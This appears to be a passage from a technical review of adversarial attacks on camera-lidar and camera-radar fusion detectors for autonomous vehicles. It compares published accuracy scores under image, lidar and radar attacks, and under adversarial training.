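Yang, Chen and colleagues use TransFusion without its camera input as their lidar-only baseline, which scores 0.651 on the validation set. The camera therefore adds 4.8 points to DeepInteraction, not 0.7. This makes it less surprising that image attacks could hide a vehicle and a traffic cone from DeepInteraction. With this correction, the camera adds between 3.0 and 8.8 points to the five detectors in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

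The same baseline suits TransFusion well, because its training starts with the lidar-only version and adds the camera in a second stage. For BEVFusion-MIT, Cheng and colleagues list an mAP of 57.6% for the lidar-only version and 66.4% for the matching fused version. The fused model that Zhu and colleagues attacked scored about 2 points higher than that before the attack, so its lidar-only baseline might also be somewhat higher.

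The next table compares these baselines with the mAP that Zhu and colleagues measured after changing only the images:

| Change to the camera images | TransFusion | BEVFusion-MIT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| One patch pattern per class, 10% of each object's size | 65.0 | 61.4 |
| A new patch for each object and frame, 1% of its size | 62.5 | 57.0 |
| Every pixel, by at most 1 brightness level | 48.7 | 30.7 |
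| **Published lidar-only score** | **65.1** | **57.6** |

With random noise, both fused detectors still did better than lidar alone. General-purpose patches lowered TransFusion to about its lidar-only score, while BEVFusion-MIT stayed above its lidar-only score. When the attacker could compute a new change for every frame, both detectors did worse than lidar alone. Tiny patches cancelled the camera's whole contribution to BEVFusion-MIT, and changing every pixel by one brightness level lowered its score to almost 50% below that of lidar alone.

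A fused detector can therefore do worse than one that uses only the untouched sensor. The clearest evidence comes from white-box attacks that change each image inside the vehicle's software, which are hard to carry out on a road. In the test that used one patch pattern per class, which is closer to what someone could print, the fused detectors did about as well as lidar alone or better.

A vehicle that ignored its camera to resist attacks would also miss more cyclists in ordinary traffic. Compared with lidar-only TransFusion, DeepInteraction, which uses both sensors, raises AP from 56.0% to 67.8% for bicycles and from 72.1% to 79.0% for motorcycles, but only from 86.5% to 88.5% for cars.

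TransFusion's camera adds 2.1 points of mAP without an attack (67.2 against 65.1), while changes of one brightness level remove 18.5. As a rough calculation, if mAP simply averaged over frames, the camera would raise the average as long as fewer than about 11% of frames were attacked. Real attacks will probably be much rarer than that. But an attacker can choose the moment when a missed object is most dangerous, so average accuracy understates the risk.

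These baselines are not comparable with scores from attacks on a single scene. A road patch lowered BEVFusion-PKU's mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, but those scores cover seven classes at one stop at a traffic light. The published lidar-only score of 0.649 covers ten classes across the whole validation set, where the unattacked fused detector scores 0.679 rather than 0.824. Nobody has reported a lidar-only score on the traffic-light frames, so it is unclear whether the patch made fusion worse than lidar alone.

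The conclusion is probably still right in this case. The patch lowered pedestrian AP from 0.990 to 0.242, while lidar-only TransFusion reaches a pedestrian AP of 0.866 on the validation set. A lidar-only detector would have to do unusually badly in that scene to score below 0.242. We can't make a similar estimate for the patches on single vehicles, because Cheng and colleagues measured one object's confidence score, which is not on the same scale as mAP. Running a lidar-only version on the frames from both tests would take little work and would settle the question.

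Wang and colleagues had the models to compare fusion under attack with the untouched sensor alone, but they instead compared each fused model with the single-sensor model under the same attack. They report that every model with a camera became very inaccurate under the strongest whole-image attacks. The lidar-only model would have kept its score of 0.238, so it may well have done better than fusion.

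### Does an attacker gain from having two targets?

*Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, which Yang, Wang and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2025, argues that extra sensors make a detector more vulnerable because they open new channels for attack. In the CARLA driving simulator, the researchers attacked the camera by attaching patches to vehicles and pedestrians across a sequence of frames. To attack the lidar as well, they added an object with an optimised shape. The fused detector was DAL, which combines camera and lidar features using convolutional networks.

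| Detector | Attack | mAP for cars | mAP for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (camera only) | None | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet (camera only) | Camera | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D (camera only, two frames) | Camera, latest frame | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D (camera only, two frames) | Camera, all frames | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL (camera and lidar) | Camera, all frames | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| DAL (camera and lidar) | Camera and lidar | 0.00 | 0.00 |

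These results show that an attacker who reaches every input can defeat DAL completely, but not that the second sensor made it more vulnerable. The camera attack that reduced BEVDet4D's score to zero left DAL with about the same score as an unattacked BEVDet, so the attacker had to do more to defeat the fused detector. Yang, Wang and colleagues do not report DAL's score without an attack, which is needed to measure how much damage the camera attack did. They also do not report its score when only the lidar is attacked, which would show whether adding lidar gave the attacker an easier target.

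The paper's abstract also states that attacks computed on DAL transfer to BEVFusion and significantly lower its performance, but the paper gives no scores for BEVFusion. In its only transfer result, an attack computed on BEVDet4D lowered BEVFormer's mAP from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians. Neither detector uses lidar, so this result is not evidence of transfer between fusion detectors. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between detectors with similar architectures, which is another reason the BEVFusion scores are needed.

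It is hard to measure how much an attacker gains by choosing which sensor to attack, because changes in brightness and shifts of lidar points have no common scale. Zhu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing every combination of four limits on image changes and four on lidar changes. TransFusion was more robust than BEVFusion-MIT when they changed only the images, and less robust when they changed only the lidar points. When they changed both, BEVFusion-MIT's performance tended to drop more.

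They attribute these differences to BEVFusion-MIT's earlier use of the image. Relying more on the camera helps BEVFusion-MIT somewhat when the lidar data are false, but it also makes attacks on the image more effective. Shifting a detector's reliance from one sensor to the other may therefore only change which sensor an attacker should choose.

Whether to add a camera to a lidar-only vehicle also depends on the attacker's equipment. An attacker with a printer but no laser cannot attack the lidar, so adding a camera gives that attacker a target. An attacker with a lidar spoofer can already attack the vehicle, and a camera may help reject the false points. Lidar alone is not safe either. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, found that recent lidar-only detectors are as vulnerable to adversarial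 attacks as older ones, although the recent ones are more accurate.

An attacker who can choose which sensor to attack does at least as well as one limited to either sensor. That does not establish whether a fused detector's worst result is worse than a single-sensor detector's worst result. Testing this would require realistic attacks on both sensors of a fused detector and on matching single-sensor versions, all on the same scenes. In 2D detection, Wang and colleagues came closest to such a test, and fusion did better in each matched comparison. Even when the attacker could choose the sensor, their fused models were therefore no weaker than the weaker of the two single-sensor models, though they might have been weaker than the stronger one.

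### Hardening one sensor can expose the other

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked data, raises the question of choice again, because a developer may protect one sensor and leave an attacker free to use the other. Wang and colleagues trained their fused models on image attacks that changed colours by up to 2 levels, on lidar attacks that moved points by up to 30 centimetres, or on both at once. This is how robustness changed compared with ordinary training:

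| Attacks used in training | Robustness to image attacks | Robustness to lidar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | Early fusion mostly worse; late fusion better when the attack covers the whole image | Worse, and much worse after training on whole-image attacks |
| Lidar only | Usually worse | Better when the attack moves all points; worse when it moves only points on cars |
| Both | Early fusion slightly better against whole-image attacks; late fusion worse | Better when the attack moves all points; worse when it moves only points on cars |

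Training against attacks on one sensor therefore usually made the networks more vulnerable to attacks on the other. This may be because training only against camera attacks shifts the weight on the shared information towards the lidar, as it does in Kim and Ghosh's linear model. In the earlier example with a shared weight of 10, moving from an even split to 0 on the camera and 10 on the lidar reduces the error from a camera attack from 3 to 0.5, but raises the error from a lidar attack from 3 to 5.5. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this shift occurred in their networks.

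The linear model cannot explain why training on image attacks often made early fusion less robust to image attacks too. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker. After training on attacks that covered the whole image, a late-fusion model drew a very large box around a car. The box no longer showed where the car ended, so a planner could not use it to work out how much room was left.

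Restricting the training attacks to the areas around cars did less damage, as the mAP scores on unaltered KITTI data show:

| Attacks used in training | Early fusion | Late fusion | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.441 |
| Whole image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.346 |
| Image, cars only | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.380 |
| All lidar points | 0.398 | 0.403 | – |
| Lidar points on cars only | 0.412 | 0.417 | – |
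| Whole image and all lidar points | 0.424 | 0.405 | – |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | – |

Training on both sensors with attacks limited to cars preserved the most accuracy. It was also almost always the most robust form of joint training, even against attacks on the whole image or all lidar points, but the gains over ordinary training were small. After adversarial training, fusion lost most of its advantage over the camera-only model against image attacks limited to cars.

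Adversarial training on image attacks did not help early fusion against most white-box image attacks, but it clearly reduced the damage when the attacker had no access to the fused model. Wang and colleagues tested this second case by computing image attacks on the camera-only model and applying them to early fusion.

Training AVOD against attacks on one sensor made it slightly more robust to attacks on that sensor and less robust to attacks on the other. Training against attacks on both made it much more robust to image attacks than training against lidar attacks alone, with little change in its robustness to lidar attacks. Park and colleagues had found that adversarial training was their best defence against attacks that hide vehicles from AVOD, but they attacked only the image, so they could not tell whether an attacker would then have done better by attacking the lidar.

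### The same question for cameras and radar

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied camera–radar rather than camera–lidar fusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Radar measures distance and speed well but returns far fewer points than lidar, so the camera usually dominates this kind of fusion. The researchers tested two object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and three models that estimate distance for the pixels of an image. They altered data from one sensor at a time in nuScenes recordings and limited the camera changes to the front camera.

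The camera attacks used blur or the distortion from an extra lens, and the radar attacks changed distances, removed points or added false ones. These are the detectors' mAP scores at the strongest attack settings. The scores without an attack differ between the camera and radar tests, so each attack's score is comparable only with the baseline from its own test.

| Sensor altered | Change | RADIANT | CRN |
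|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 0.363 | 0.473 |
| Camera | Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 |
| Camera | Extra lens | 0.270 | 0.366 |
| Radar | None | 0.380 | 0.575 |
| Radar | Distance errors of 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 |
| Radar | 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 |
| Radar | 50% more points, all false | 0.372 | 0.537 |

The camera changes lowered each detector's mAP by about a quarter, while the radar changes lowered it by at most 4% for RADIANT and 8% for CRN. The difference was larger for distance estimation, where one model's average error rose fivefold when the image had strong vertical blur, but by only 13% when the radar distances were wrong by 200%.

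Seven of the eight camera attacks lowered RADIANT's score to between 0.270 and 0.272 at their strongest settings, although they distorted the image very differently. By then, RADIANT was probably detecting almost nothing in the front camera's view and getting its remaining score from the other five cameras. If so, the intact radar did almost nothing to make up for the lost camera. Zhou and colleagues do not give separate scores for the front view, and they tested no camera-only or radar-only models, so their study cannot show directly how much fusion helped.

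It does show that the more heavily a detector relies on a sensor, the more damage a fault in that sensor can do. This fits the camera–lidar detectors that suffer most when lidar data are missing. But the attacks were not optimised against the models. Image changes optimised against AVOD and DeepInteraction did severe damage through the camera, the sensor that contributed less, and an optimised radar attack might do the same.

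Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of the radar attacks partly to filtering. The object detectors usually find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. Frustum PointNet filters out naively spoofed lidar points for much the same reason, but it keeps them when they lie inside the frustum of a real car. False radar points that matched an object in the image might also pass the filter. Zhou and colleagues added false points as a percentage of the existing ones and reported no test with points placed to match objects in the image.

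As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose estimating each sensor's reliability and reducing the weight of the less reliable one. One of their suggested checks compares the camera's distance estimate with the radar's:

e = |d_camera − d_radar| / (σ_camera + σ_radar)

where d is a distance and σ is its uncertainty. (Their version adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) If the camera puts a car at 25 metres with an uncertainty of 2.5 metres, and the radar puts it at 32 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5, then e = 7/3 ≈ 2.3, a clear disagreement. The number does not show which sensor is wrong, so they suggest also comparing each sensor with a prediction from earlier frames. They have not built or tested this system. A gradual attack, like the one with which Hallyburton and colleagues deceived a tracker, would be a demanding test for it.
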